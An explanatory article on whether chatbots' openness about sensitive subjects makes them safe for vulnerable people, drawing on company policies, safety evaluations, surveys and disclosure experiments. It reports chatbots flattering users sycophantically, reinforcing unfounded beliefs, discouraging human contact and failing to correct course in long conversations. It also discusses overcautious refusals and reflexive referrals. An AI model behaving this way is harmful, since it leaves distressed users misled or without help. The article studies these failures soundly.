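# Does a chatbot's readiness to discuss taboo and personal subjects make it safe for vulnerable people?

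## Why willingness to talk and safety are different things

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are programs that converse in ordinary language, and they will discuss almost any subject at any hour. People bring them questions about sex, debt, abuse, addiction, grief and thoughts of suicide, including some they have never asked another person. The evidence is uneven on whether these conversations help people, especially those who are ill, in crisis, isolated or young.

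Suppose a man in his fifties has been finding blood in the toilet for three weeks. He is ashamed and has not told his wife, but at one in the morning he describes it to a chatbot on his phone. The chatbot answers at once in a matter-of-fact tone. It explains that haemorrhoids are a common cause and bowel cancer a rarer one, and suggests seeing a doctor.

The man found out within seconds that the chatbot will talk about his problem, but nothing on his screen shows whether talking to it is good for him. If he books an appointment because he finally has words for the problem, the conversation has helped him. If he takes "common" to mean that nothing is wrong, and comes back every night for a month to hear it again, the same patient replies have helped him put off seeing the doctor.

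People confided in ELIZA, a program that the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum described in 1966, even though it had no understanding or judgement. It mostly picked out keywords and turned users' statements back to them as questions. Weizenbaum later recalled that his secretary, who had watched him build it, asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it alone.

### How a chatbot comes to discuss sensitive subjects

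A language model becomes able to discuss taboo and personal subjects before anyone decides what it should talk about. A company first trains it to predict an enormous body of human writing, including medical textbooks, advice columns, fiction about sex and violence, and forum posts by people in despair. The model can then continue a conversation about any of these. At this stage it has no policy on what to say, and it would continue a harmful text as readily as a helpful one.

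The company then trains the model to give the replies it wants. Anthropic, which makes Claude, describes using reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for appropriate answers. The company defines "appropriate" using people's feedback about how Claude should act and material it generates from its own idea of Claude's character. A chatbot picks up much of its manner at this stage. Ratings can also teach it sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter users more than the facts or their interests warrant.

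Company rules also affect what a chatbot will discuss. Some shape the model's training. Others are applied outside the model, where the company can edit them at any time. For example, Anthropic gives Claude a "system prompt", a set of standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation, and runs a separate small model that scans conversations for signs of suicide risk. A company can therefore widen or narrow the range of subjects its chatbot will discuss without making the model any better at judging what a particular person needs.

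OpenAI's handling of sexual content shows how much such settings can change. The first version of its Model Spec, the rule book for its models published in May 2024, flatly prohibited "not safe for work" content. By February 2025 OpenAI was stressing that no idea is inherently off limits, as long as the model causes no significant harm. That October its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would soon write erotica for verified adults. *OpenAI says yes to "erotica" for adult users* (Axios, 2025) quotes him as saying the company had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of concern for mental health, which he said made it worse for the many users who had no such problems. Five months later OpenAI put the plan on hold indefinitely. *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (AFP, 2026) describes objections from staff and investors' worries about reputation. In September 2026 the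 feature still had no launch date, according to *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) in the Brazilian newspaper Crítica.

Altman tied the planned loosening to better safeguards and said that OpenAI had managed to "mitigate the serious mental health issues". It may have, but changing what a chatbot may discuss is separate work from building safeguards. A user who notices that a chatbot has become franker learns only that the permissions changed.

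### What one published policy allows and requires

The Model Spec that OpenAI (2025) published in October 2025 is unusually explicit about both willingness to talk and safety. Under its principle "No topic is off limits", the model should never avoid a subject merely because it is sensitive or controversial. In the sample replies, OpenAI counts it as a violation to refuse a plain question about what happens during intercourse, or to moralize when a husband asks whether it is all right to read erotica with his wife.

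Each rule in the document has a level of authority, which determines who may override it. "Developers" here are the businesses that build products on OpenAI's models.

| Rule in the Model Spec (October 2025) | Level | Who can override it |
|---|---|---|
| No topic is off limits | Guideline | Developers and users, even by implication |
| Support users in mental health discussions | User | Developers and users, by explicit instruction |
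| Give information without regulated (medical, legal, financial) advice | Developer | Developers, by explicit instruction |
| Do not encourage self-harm, delusions or mania | Root | Nobody, unless OpenAI rewrites the rule |
| Respect the user's real-world ties | Root | Nobody, unless OpenAI rewrites the rule |

This ordering ranks openness about subjects lowest and two of the rules that protect the person highest. The rule on supportive conversation is in between, so a business can change it. Two products that run on the same model may therefore treat a distressed user rather differently.

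When a user seems to be at risk, OpenAI's policy requires the model to keep talking and also sets rules for how it should respond. The model should acknowledge the person's feelings without judgement and, where appropriate, encourage them to seek other support or offer a crisis line. It should avoid unrealistic reassurance, diagnosis and recommendations of particular treatments, and it should never change the subject or quit the conversation. If a user admits to suicidal thoughts, OpenAI treats three kinds of reply as violations: a bare disclaimer with a hotline number, general cheerfulness about life, and a change of topic. If a user voices a delusion, the model should affirm the feeling without affirming the belief. If a user is lonely, it should be warm without suggesting that it understands them in a way other people never could.

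All of this describes what OpenAI wants. The company acknowledges in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that its released models do not yet fully reflect the Spec. Training can lag behind the rules or accidentally teach the opposite, and it cannot cover every situation that comes up in real use. A model can also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then behave differently in new situations. A published policy is therefore weak evidence of how a company's chatbot behaves, though it is good evidence of what the company intends.

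A stricter policy doesn't automatically make a chatbot safer either. If the chatbot refuses to answer the man with the bleeding, he may not ask anyone else. Askell and Carlsmith warn in *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's description of the character it intends for its model, that an unhelpful answer is never automatically safe, since it can fail people who are looking for important information or support. They also warn that a model taught always to recommend professional help when emotions come up, even when this does the person no good, might generalise the lesson into a habit of putting its own protection first.

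### Kinds of chatbot and kinds of user

A general-purpose chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is made for any task and was not designed or tested by its maker as a health service. Anthropic says in its protocol on suicide and self-harm that Claude is "not designed as a therapist" or as a substitute for clinical care. A companion chatbot, such as those on Character.AI or Replika, plays a lasting character as the user's friend, partner or confidant, so attachment is part of the product. A therapy chatbot delivers a psychological treatment, usually with clinical content and some human monitoring.

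Findings about one kind of chatbot do not carry over to the others. A trial of a therapy chatbot in which clinicians read the transcripts shows little about what happens when someone talks to ChatGPT alone. The kinds also overlap. Axios notes that Grok, the general chatbot from Elon Musk's company, offers companions designed for sexual role-play, and Askell and Carlsmith allow businesses to give Claude another name and personality. Many people also use a general-purpose chatbot as a companion or therapist, even though it wasn't designed to be one.

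Vulnerable users are people who are more likely to receive bad advice or false reassurance, or to be harmed by it, because they are ill, in crisis, isolated or young. Apart from youth, most of these conditions can begin and end within weeks. A woman who has used a chatbot for years to draft emails becomes a vulnerable user in the month after her husband's funeral, on the same account and with the same settings. The man in the example may be an ordinary adult with an embarrassing problem, and the reply may serve him well. But if his father died of bowel cancer, or if he spends hours each night checking his body for disease, the same reply could harm him by reassuring him too much or by encouraging the checking.

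A chatbot often cannot tell whether a user is vulnerable. OpenAI concedes that the assistant "rarely knows the user's full situation", and companies rely on rough signs. Askell and Carlsmith suggest more care in consumer apps than when programmers connect to the model directly, because vulnerable people are more likely to use the apps. Age gets the most attention. Anthropic requires users of its Claude app to be 18 or over, while OpenAI estimates from behaviour whether a ChatGPT user is an adult. OpenAI has its models take extra care with teenagers on subjects including self-harm, romantic role-play, body image and requests to keep secrets about unsafe behaviour. Bereavement and isolation are harder to detect than age, and a user may never mention them.

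### What safety would consist of

Calling a chatbot safe for someone means making four claims that can be checked: its individual replies are sound, they stay sound over a long conversation, using it does not leave the person worse off over time, and someone notices when it fails and takes responsibility for the failure.

Single replies are the easiest to test, because a tester can send one message and have experts or another model grade the reply. Anthropic found that its three Claude 4.5 models, which newer ones have since replaced, responded appropriately to between 98.6% and 99.3% of messages that showed a clear risk of suicide or self-harm. The models almost never refused harmless questions on the same subjects. If safety depended only on single replies, these figures would be nearly enough to show that the models handle this one danger safely.

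Claude models did worse in long conversations than on single messages. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 97.2% on single messages, but responded appropriately in only 56% of scenarios in Anthropic's tests over many messages. The newer Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 86% and 78% on the longer test. That test also has more demanding criteria, such as whether the model asks clarifying questions and offers resources without being overbearing, so length alone may not explain the whole drop. Still, a good first reply doesn't reliably predict good replies later in a conversation.

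OpenAI points out that an ordinary-looking request can mean something quite different after earlier signs of distress, but a model can take this into account only if it connects the two. In a long conversation, it may no longer have access to both. OpenAI explains that when a ChatGPT conversation grows too long for the model to process, the system cuts the history down, and the user may not know which parts are gone. A model may also fail to change course when a conversation has already gone wrong. Anthropic tested this by giving its models real past conversations to continue, some of which older versions of Claude had handled poorly. Where the subject was suicide, self-harm or other mental health struggles, Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91% of the time. In a broader set of conversations where Claude may have been sycophantic, Opus 4.5, the more agreeable model to confide in, corrected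 course only 10% of the time, compared with 37% for the smaller Haiku 4.5. Anthropic attributes Haiku's higher rate to training that emphasised pushback, which could feel excessive to the user in testing.

Even a good transcript doesn't show what happened to the person afterwards. Someone can receive sensible replies for a month and end it lonelier, or with an untreated illness. Askell and Carlsmith observe that it is easy to build technology that serves people's short-term interest "to their long-term detriment". They apply this concern to emotional support, which Claude may give while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support. Only a study that follows users over time can establish whether they keep those other sources. OpenAI accepted the need for such evidence in the case of erotica when it told the Financial Times that it wanted long-term research on explicit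 conversations and emotional attachment before deciding on a product.

When a therapist misses a warning sign, someone else may notice, because therapists usually have a supervisor, a licensing body and notes that a colleague can read. For Claude, Anthropic describes automated detection of suicidal or self-harming thoughts, a banner that directs the user to a helpline, and internal procedures for concerns that reach the company in other ways, such as a user's report. These are real safeguards, but the person in crisis still has to call the helpline, and the safeguards cover only one kind of danger. The man with the bleeding hasn't mentioned suicide, so they wouldn't detect his problem, and if he never sees a doctor, the company will most likely never find out.

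## Surveys and usage figures: who confides in chatbots and why

Survey estimates of the share of people who have talked to a chatbot about their feelings or mental health range from about one in forty to more than half. Bodner, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to understanding how many people use AI for mental health support*, found reports ranging from 3% to 70% of AI users. They settled on 27% as an approximation and warned that researchers have no agreed definition of what they are counting. Much of the spread comes from differences in whom researchers asked and how they worded the question.

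### How many people do it

The best recent figures for young Americans come from *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026). The researchers used a panel that the research institute RAND recruits from randomly chosen postal addresses, so it can include people who would never sign up for online surveys. About 58% of those invited took part. In England, Okechukwu, Bear and colleagues (2026) analysed a questionnaire that students filled in at school, mostly in Oxfordshire and Liverpool, for *General-purpose AI as a source of mental health support amongst 24,000 adolescents*. *AI and Teenagers* reports a survey in England and Wales by the Youth Endowment Fund, which works to prevent youth violence.

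For adults, the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* includes a survey whose sample matches the British census. *From Chatbots to Confidants* (Amat-Lefort, Yazan and colleagues, 2026) used a commercial online panel in seven countries. *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI* also used a commercial panel, of Americans under 50. WBUR's *Many people now trust AI with their feelings* reports the result of a poll by KFF, an American health policy organisation.

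| Survey | Sample | What counted as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| McBain and colleagues | 1,009 Americans aged 12–21, November 2025 | Ever asking a chatbot for advice about mental health when sad, angry, nervous or stressed | 19.2% |
| Okechukwu and colleagues | 24,132 students in England, mostly 11–18, February–May 2025 | Choosing "AI/LLM platforms", with ChatGPT among the examples, from a list of kinds of mental health support used over the past year | 2.7% |
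| Youth Endowment Fund | Nearly 11,000 people aged 13–17 in England and Wales | Using an AI chatbot for mental health support in the past year | 25% |
| UK AI Security Institute | 2,028 people in the UK | Using AI for companionship, emotional support or social interaction in the past year | 33% |
| Amat-Lefort and colleagues | 4,641 people in seven countries, November 2025 | Using a chatbot for emotional support, such as managing stress, processing emotions or personal reflection | 20% to 59%, by country |
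| *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI* | 1,805 Americans aged 18–49, October 2025 | Using AI for mental health support at least once in a typical week | 35.2% |
| KFF, in WBUR | US adults | Turning to AI for mental health in the past year | 16% |

Among the young Americans, use rose with age. McBain and colleagues found that 24.1% of the 18- to 21-year-olds they surveyed had asked a chatbot for such advice.

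### Why the figures differ

The widest gap is between the two surveys of British teenagers. The Youth Endowment Fund found nine times the rate that Okechukwu and colleagues did, although both asked about the past year and their age groups overlap. Okechukwu and colleagues asked students which kinds of mental health support they had used, from websites to specialist services, and listed chatbots as one option. Many other surveys ask people what they use AI for. Okechukwu and colleagues think their approach may have produced a lower figure. Their students were also younger, with more than half in the school years for ages 11 to 14.

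The wording of survey questions matters because much of this use is casual. NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) describes a 15-year-old in Texas who was so scared of failing a chemistry test that he kept asking ChatGPT whether he would be OK. He would probably agree that he uses AI when stressed, but he might not say that he had accessed mental health support.

NPR reported on two new American surveys. Common Sense Media, an online safety group, found that nearly half of children aged 9 to 12 had used a chatbot or AI companion for any purpose. The JED Foundation, a mental health organisation, surveyed 5,500 students aged 9 to 17 and found that nearly two-thirds used chatbots both for schoolwork and for company or help when they were stressed, lonely, anxious or overwhelmed. This could mean anything from exam nerves to serious trouble, so the figure doesn't show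 how many users are vulnerable.

Regular use is much rarer than occasional use. In the survey by McBain and colleagues, about one in twelve young Americans asked a chatbot for mental health advice at least once a month. In the UK AI Security Institute's survey, 33% of people used AI for emotional purposes at some point during the year, while 8% did so weekly and 4% daily.

Some of the differences probably come from how researchers recruited participants. In KFF's poll, 16% of American adults had turned to AI for their mental health over a year, yet 35.2% of the panel in *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI* said they did so in a typical week. The two figures cannot both be right for the same population. The panel left out everyone over 49, which explains part of the gap, but people who answer online surveys for money may also be unusually heavy users of technology. In the UK, 59% of the panel that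 Amat-Lefort and colleagues surveyed counted as users, nearly twice the government institute's figure. Their British participants were younger and better educated than those in most of the other countries surveyed, and their question set no time limit.

Estimates also vary with the date of the survey. McBain's team found a rate of 13.1% in an earlier survey, which Psychiatric News' *More than one in eight U.S. youth use AI chatbots* dates to February and March 2025. The rate rose by almost half in about nine months, though the wording had changed slightly. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* lists estimates ranging from 5%, among 428 American students in early 2024, to 49%, in a sample of American adults who all had a past or present mental health condition.

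The postal sample gives the most reliable figures for young Americans. By late 2025, about one in five had asked a chatbot for this kind of help, and fewer than one in ten did so every month.

### What the companies count

Companies can count conversations without relying on people's memories. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so this came to about 1.2 million people a week.

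The estimate leaves out anyone who only hints at such thoughts, and it depends on how well OpenAI's software recognises the signs. It also covers only one week. Different people are in crisis from week to week, so the number over a year must be larger, but the weekly figure does not show by how much. It also does not show what ChatGPT replied or what the person did next.

Anthropic estimated in 2025 that 2.9% of conversations with Claude were emotional ones, in which people sought support, personal advice or company. This is a share of conversations, so it can be low even if surveys find that a high share of people confide in chatbots. Suppose that 100 people each have 30 conversations with a chatbot in a month, and that 33 of them talk about their feelings in three of those conversations. Then 33% of the users have confided in the chatbot, but only 99 of the 3,000 conversations, or 3.3%,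 were emotional.

### Who the users are

Young people in distress are more likely than others to use chatbots for support. In a large survey of American college students in 2024–2025, 18% used generative AI for their mental health, according to Neuroscience News' *Young People Turn to AI for Mental Health Support*. Mass General Brigham's *Study finds highly distressed students use AI for mental health* reports that students with severe depression, severe anxiety or suicidal thoughts were about twice as likely to do so. In England, Okechukwu and colleagues found more use among students who had harmed themselves, were often lonely or often lacked food. The Youth Endowment Fund found that 38% of teenagers who had been victims of serious violence had used a chatbot for support, compared with 23% of those with no experience of it.

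There is only weak evidence that chatbots mainly serve people who have nowhere else to go. Of the English students who had used AI for support, 92.1% had also received support elsewhere, and nearly half had used formal services. Among adults, Amat-Lefort and colleagues found that users tended to be aged 25 to 44, well educated and, by their own estimate, of higher social standing. Many had mixed motives. Almost half said they used chatbots to manage stress and anxiety, and nearly as many said they were experimenting out of curiosity.

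None of these surveys can show whether chatbots improve or worsen people's mental health. *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*, a survey of 20,847 people, found that those who used AI daily for any purpose had 30% higher odds of at least moderate depression. Depressed people may turn to AI more, heavy use may worsen depression, or something else, such as losing a job, may lead to both. The JED Foundation found worse mental health among students who used AI when distressed, but its head of research, Kayla Anderson, told NPR that the data could not show which came first.

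Users mostly say that chatbots help, but the proportion depends on the answers a survey offers. Among the young Americans who had asked for advice, 91.7% called it helpful, compared with 55.9% of users in the English schools. The American figure combines 25.0% who chose "very helpful" with 66.7% who chose "somewhat helpful". The English survey offered "neither helpful nor unhelpful" instead of "somewhat helpful", and 31.4% of users chose it, so the two groups may have had much the same experience. Among the English users, 63.2% said they would have liked more support, which means many who found chatbots helpful still wanted more.

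Average results can also hide harm to a minority. In a British poll reported in Mental Health UK's *Over one in three using AI Chatbots for mental health support*, 66% of people who had used chatbots for their mental health found them beneficial, and 20% said a chatbot had helped them avoid a possible crisis. Yet 11% said chatbots had triggered or worsened symptoms of psychosis. Some respondents may have used the word "psychosis" loosely, but the figure is too high to dismiss without a closer look.

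Other people often know nothing about these conversations. McBain and colleagues found that 63.3% of young people who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice had told no one about it. Only 16.4% had told a trusted adult, such as a parent, teacher or doctor. If a chatbot gave bad advice to someone who hadn't told a trusted adult, no such adult would be in a position to correct it. These figures don't show whether chatbots have made young people more secretive. The researchers knew of no comparable figure for how many hide ordinary therapy from their parents, and some of these young people might otherwise have asked nobody.

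### People with serious mental health problems

Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026), in *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, studied people whom a chatbot's mistakes could seriously harm. They first analysed 230 Reddit posts about AI and mental distress, and based a questionnaire on the themes they found. They then surveyed 202 American adults through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. All had used a chatbot for emotional support in the past year. In that year, each had also had suicidal thoughts, harmed themselves, received emergency or inpatient psychiatric care, or had symptoms of, or treatment for, a diagnosed condition. Just over half had wished to be dead or had thought of killing themselves.

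Everyone in the sample already used chatbots for support, so the survey cannot measure how common such use is among people this unwell. It also leaves out people who have died or were too ill to complete a long questionnaire.

The most common reason these people gave for turning to AI, which 62.4% chose, was that they did not want to burden or worry another person. Another 53.0% feared judgement or misunderstanding, and 40.1% said they had nobody they trusted to talk to. Fewer cited lack of access to treatment. While 30.7% said they could not afford professional help and 29.2% that they could not get it soon enough, most (71.3%) were in therapy, on psychiatric medication or both. About a fifth were afraid of what might happen if they told a professional. One participant was caring for a husband with Alzheimer's disease, and nobody else could watch him if the participant went into hospital.

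These answers should be interpreted cautiously because the questionnaire offered four reasons to do with other people and only two to do with cost or waiting, which gave the first kind more chances to rank first. Most of the sample was also in treatment, so it contained fewer people who could not get it. A survey can only record the reasons people give, so it would take an experiment to find out whether they disclose more when no human can judge them.

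If the fear of being a burden does drive people to chatbots, a chatbot that is always willing to listen may leave that fear in place. Someone who turns to ChatGPT every time they have a bad night never finds out whether their sister would have minded a call. Varadarajan and colleagues raise this as a possibility, citing experiments in which people underestimated how willing others were to help. They also suggest that a chatbot could instead help someone rehearse what to say to another person.

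#### Similar benefits, higher costs

Among the participants, 74.8% said their conversations with AI were often or very often helpful or relieving, and 3.0% said they were often or very often harmful or destabilising. People who had had suicidal thoughts in the past year reported about as much benefit as other participants, but more negative effects.

The researchers measured these differences in standard deviations, which reflect how widely scores vary within a group. A difference of 0.2 is commonly called small and 0.8 large. People with suicidal thoughts scored 0.57 higher on exposure to harmful behaviour by the chatbot, 0.47 higher on reliance and 0.42 higher on destabilising experiences. The two groups found the chatbot similarly helpful, so a company that measured only how helpful users found it would miss these differences.

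Chatbot behaviour was "harm-facilitating" in the study if it encouraged or normalised something harmful, discouraged the person from talking to other people, or reinforced an unfounded belief. Of the participants, 54.0% had experienced at least one of these in the past year. The share was 44.1% among people without active suicidal thoughts, 66.7% among those with them, and 90.5% among people who had spent a night in a psychiatric hospital.

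That last figure describes 19 of only 21 people. A standard margin of error would run from about 71% to 97%, so the exact number means little, but the trend is harder to attribute to chance. Heavier use does not explain it either, since people who used AI more often for support did not report more of this behaviour. People who are more unwell may bring chatbots more dangerous material, giving them more opportunities to respond badly.

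The researchers did not see the conversations, and self-report could distort these figures in either direction. A participant in a low mood might remember an ordinary reply as harmful. People can report that a chatbot reinforced an unfounded belief only if they now see the belief as unfounded, so anyone who still holds it would go uncounted. A single answer of "rarely" was enough to count a person as exposed.

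Some people at risk also reported benefits. Of the 107 participants for whom staying safe from suicidal or self-harming urges was a very important goal, 65 said AI helped them with it often or almost every time, while for the other 42 it helped less often. Participants whose chatbots more often helped them organise their thoughts were also more likely to say they had put off acting on such urges.

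#### What they wanted from a chatbot

Participants rated honesty about uncertainty and limits the most important of seven qualities, with 87.6% calling it very or extremely important. Emotional warmth ranked last, though it still averaged about four out of five. Nearly three-quarters had encountered sycophancy, which was more closely associated with bad outcomes than any other behaviour in the survey. People who are upset may not choose the qualities they say they want in a questionnaire.

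The participants also ranked six ways a chatbot might respond to someone who discloses suicidal thoughts. The most popular was to acknowledge the person first and then show crisis resources, which is close to OpenAI's rules for its models. Participants were divided over immediately connecting the person to a human, which 21.8% ranked first and 24.8% ranked last. Those who had had suicidal thoughts had a weaker preference for crisis resources and human hand-offs than the others. The scenario was hypothetical, and a response that people dislike may still protect them.

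Chatbots had suggested professional or crisis support, such as a hotline or emergency service, to 89.1% of participants. But people who received this suggestion more often were no more likely to say they had contacted a professional. The odds ratio was 1.09, where 1 means no link, but the margin of error ran from 0.66 to 1.86, which is wide enough to include a useful effect. Many participants were also already seeing a professional, so a referral could make less difference to them.

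Suggestions to contact a friend, relative or peer had a clearer link to what people did. Each step up in how often a chatbot made them went with about twice the odds that the person had contacted someone they trusted. They were even more closely linked to contacting a professional than professional referrals were. These suggestions may help people get past the fear of being a burden. But people with close friends may also mention them more, which prompts the chatbot to suggest them, and a one-off survey cannot separate the two explanations. The advice may be of little use to the 16.3% of participants who said AI was their only mental health support, 70% of whom had had suicidal thoughts in the past year.

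## Experiments on disclosure: why people tell a machine what they hide from people

Distressed users often say they confide in chatbots because they fear judgement. Several research teams have tested this explanation with experiments that vary either how shameful a given problem is or who seems to be listening to a given conversation.

### Competence against judgement

Eric So of MIT and Abigail Sussman and Fiona Yang of the University of Chicago argue that people who need advice weigh an adviser's competence against the risk of being judged. Vereckey describes their theory and the three experiments behind it in *Clients prefer AI to human advisers when the details are embarrassing*. People generally rate human advisers as more competent than AI ones, whether the subject is money, medicine, technology or careers, but a human adviser may also think less of them. When a problem is nobody's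 fault, that risk is small and people prefer the more skilled human. As the problem becomes more shameful, the risk grows while the human's advantage in skill stays the same, and at some point the person would rather tell the machine.

In the first experiment, 965 participants imagined a problem such as a large credit card debt. Some read that the cause was beyond their control, such as medical bills, and others read that it was frivolous spending. Most participants wanted to explain the problem to a human, except when the cause was embarrassing.

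The second experiment, with 744 people, varied both how embarrassing the problem was and how competent the advisers seemed. Participants saw independent experts' ratings and descriptions of each adviser. A sufficiently embarrassing problem, such as getting caught exaggerating their qualifications, could push people towards the AI. They could also be drawn to it if it seemed competent enough, even when the problem was nothing to be ashamed of. If the theory is right, the better people think of chatbots' abilities, the less shame it will take for them to turn to one.

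Participants in the third experiment wrote to either a human or an AI adviser about an embarrassing money or technology problem of their own. The researchers paid them more for disclosing more. Two independent reviewers scored how directly each person admitted the cause, how much detail they gave and whether they tried to justify themselves. People tried to justify themselves 33% of the time to a human and 15% of the time to an AI.

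This is the most persuasive of the three results because it concerns what people wrote about their own lives, not what they thought they would do. It fits the theory, since people have little reason to make excuses to something whose opinion of them doesn't matter. But people can make fewer excuses without disclosing more. Someone who explains that he overspent in the months after his divorce is justifying himself, but he is also telling the adviser something useful. The experiment also paid people for being open, so it provides little evidence of how much they would volunteer unpaid.

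In So's view, this openness has a benefit. An adviser who doesn't know the cause of a problem can't do much to stop it happening again. Zaino, in *AI Financial Advisors and the Surprising Ways We Put Trust in AI*, quotes the paper's warning that the risk of judgement "can suppress the very disclosure" that would make advice worthwhile. A gambler who blames his debts on medical bills will get advice about medical bills, even from an excellent adviser. If he admits to a chatbot that he gambles, he may get advice about gambling, but that depends on the chatbot's reply, which these experiments did not assess.

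### Studies that complicate the theory

Less fear of judgement does not always lead people to say more. *Digital Confessions* (Croes, Antheunis and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 286 people in which the conversation partner was a human or a chatbot and showed high or low empathy. People feared judgement less from the chatbot but trusted the human more, and they rated what they had disclosed to each as equally intimate. Only their sense of anonymity directly affected intimacy.

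The two sets of results may be compatible. So and his colleagues asked people which adviser they would choose for a shameful problem, whereas Croes and colleagues compared what people said to a partner they already had. Shame could affect whom people approach without much affecting what they say once they are talking. A human partner in an experiment is also a stranger the participant need never meet again, which makes confession easier than with a bank manager or a family doctor.

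Anonymity also mattered in *Overcoming the Stigma Barrier* (2024), which reports online experiments and one field experiment. People generally preferred human experts to chatbots, but less strongly when the subject carried a stigma. Concern about anonymity (whether the listener knows who you are) accounted for the shift, while concern about privacy (what happens to the information afterwards) did not.

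One small study appears to contradict the idea that people disclose more to machines. *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* (Dolan, 2025) describes how Gabriella Warren-Smith, Guy Laban and colleagues had 22 adults talk to two chatbots that followed the same script. They introduced one as "Chatbot D12" and the other as "Sam", a human research assistant. People wrote more to Sam and found the conversation more comforting, although most suspected that Sam was a chatbot too.

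The result is tentative because the study had only 22 participants. The questions were also about neutral subjects such as work, social life and personal goals. People with nothing shameful to hide have little reason to avoid a human, so the trade-off theory would not predict an advantage for the machine. The more useful finding is that a name and a job title were enough to change how much people told a chatbot, even though Sam was no better than D12 at helping anyone. A company could therefore get users to disclose more just by presenting its chatbot differently.

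#### Friends, doctors and stigma

The largest of these experiments gives the least support to the idea that shame drives people to AI. For *Help me, Doctor AI?*, Reinhardt, Matthes and colleagues recruited 1,951 people in Austria, Denmark, France and Serbia in autumn 2024. Each participant imagined having a health condition, described as either mild or serious and as either routine or shameful. Participants then rated how likely they were to consult AI, a doctor or friends, from 1 to 7.

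Stigma did not make people significantly more likely to consult AI. Nor did it change their preference between AI and doctors, who remained well ahead with an average of 5.7, against 3.5 for both AI and friends. Stigma made people lean towards AI over friends, but only when the condition was mild. Even this result is fragile. Its p-value, the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no real effect, was 0.048, just under the usual cut-off of 0.05. The researchers tested many combinations of threat, stigma and country, so one of them could easily have crossed that line by luck. People's general trust in AI predicted their answers far better than anything about the condition.

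The experiment may underestimate the effect of shame in real life. Participants who read the "shameful" version rated the condition only 3.6 out of 7 for shamefulness on average, compared with 2.7 for the routine version, and an imagined illness is probably less embarrassing than a real one.

If the result holds, the man who finds blood in the toilet would be more likely to tell a chatbot instead of a friend, but no less likely to tell a doctor. Not telling a friend could still matter, because friends and relatives are often the people who insist on the appointment. The scenarios also began with a diagnosis, so the imaginary patients had presumably seen a doctor already. The experiment therefore can't show whether embarrassment keeps someone like him from making the first visit.

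These studies measure whom people choose to confide in, how comfortable they feel or how much they say. None measures whether people got good help after disclosing something. In So's third experiment, reviewers graded the participants' confessions, not the advice, and Warren-Smith's two chatbots followed a script. Readiness to confide in a chatbot is therefore evidence about the user's feelings, and it would look much the same whether the advice that followed was excellent or terrible.

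### Who can read the conversation

The appeal of a machine that doesn't judge disappears if people think a human will eventually see what they wrote, So told Vereckey. In many cases a human can see it. Anthropic's privacy policy of February 2025, which Rakoff (2026) quotes in *United States v. Heppner*, stated that the company collected both what users typed and what Claude replied, and used this material to train Claude. The policy also allowed the company to share personal data with third parties in connection with disputes or litigation, even without a subpoena.

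OpenAI uses software to scan ChatGPT conversations for signs of danger and sends some of them to human reviewers. Waldvogel and De Vynck (2026) report in *They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court* that the company alerts the police if a reviewer sees an imminent and credible risk to other people. OpenAI would not tell them how often this happens. Its published figures show that it disclosed data from more than 80 accounts in response to government and police requests in the second half of 2025, over four times as many as a year earlier. That is still very few for a service with hundreds of millions of users.

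Some of this reading protects people. If nobody at the company could see conversations, nobody there could notice that a user was planning a murder or that the chatbot was handling suicidal users badly. Complete privacy would remove a safeguard that vulnerable users might need, so a company has to trade off privacy against protection. Users may not know that the company has made this choice.

People put very personal material into chatbots. In *Trust No Bot*, Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues (2024) used a detection program and GPT-4 to label a sample of about 5,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations with OpenAI's models. More than 70% of queries contained some identifying detail, such as a name, and almost 15% touched on other sensitive matters, such as drug use or sexual preferences. One user wrote about being lonely while their parents were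 divorcing.

The 70% figure may be too high, because the detection program flagged names in fiction as readily as real ones, and much of WildChat consists of stories, many of them erotic. The users had also agreed to share their conversations in return for free access without an account. Some may have chosen the service to hide what they were doing from OpenAI, which would make sensitive subjects more common than usual. But people wrote about these subjects even though they had just agreed to share what they wrote, and the program missed many intimate details that contained no name or address.

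Conversations can also become public by accident. In the summer of 2025, ChatGPT conversations that people had shared by link began to appear in Google's results. Users had ticked a box that let search engines find them, though some probably did not realise what that meant. OpenAI soon removed the option, but by then there were copies elsewhere. *ChatGPT usage* reports that The Washington Post downloaded 93,268 shared conversations from the Internet Archive, which preserves old web pages.

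Deleting a conversation does not always erase it. In May 2025 a judge in a copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve users' conversations, including those in its temporary mode. The Nation (2025) pointed out that this affected survivors of sexual assault who had confided in ChatGPT, expecting to decide for themselves when anyone else found out. The order ended that September (*Is ChatGPT Confidential?*), but in January 2026 another judge upheld a demand that OpenAI give the newspapers suing it 20 million randomly chosen conversations. OpenAI has to remove names and phone numbers first, but a long account of someone's family, job and illness may still identify them.

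### Chat records in court

American courts generally cannot force a therapist to reveal what a patient said in treatment, with exceptions such as threats to other people. No equivalent rule covers chatbots. Laura Abelson, a law professor who specialises in evidence, told Waldvogel and De Vynck that courts are very unlikely to create one without new legislation.

OpenAI's Sam Altman wants conversations with AI to have the same protection as those with a doctor or lawyer. Robbins replies in *Against an AI Privilege* that this would be premature. Rakoff, the federal judge in the Heppner case, relied on another part of Robbins's argument, that legal privileges protect a trusting relationship between humans. One example is the relationship between a client and a professional who has duties to them and, unlike a chatbot, holds a licence and can face discipline. By this reasoning, the absence of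 a human, which leads some people to confide in a chatbot, is also a reason to deny them the privilege.

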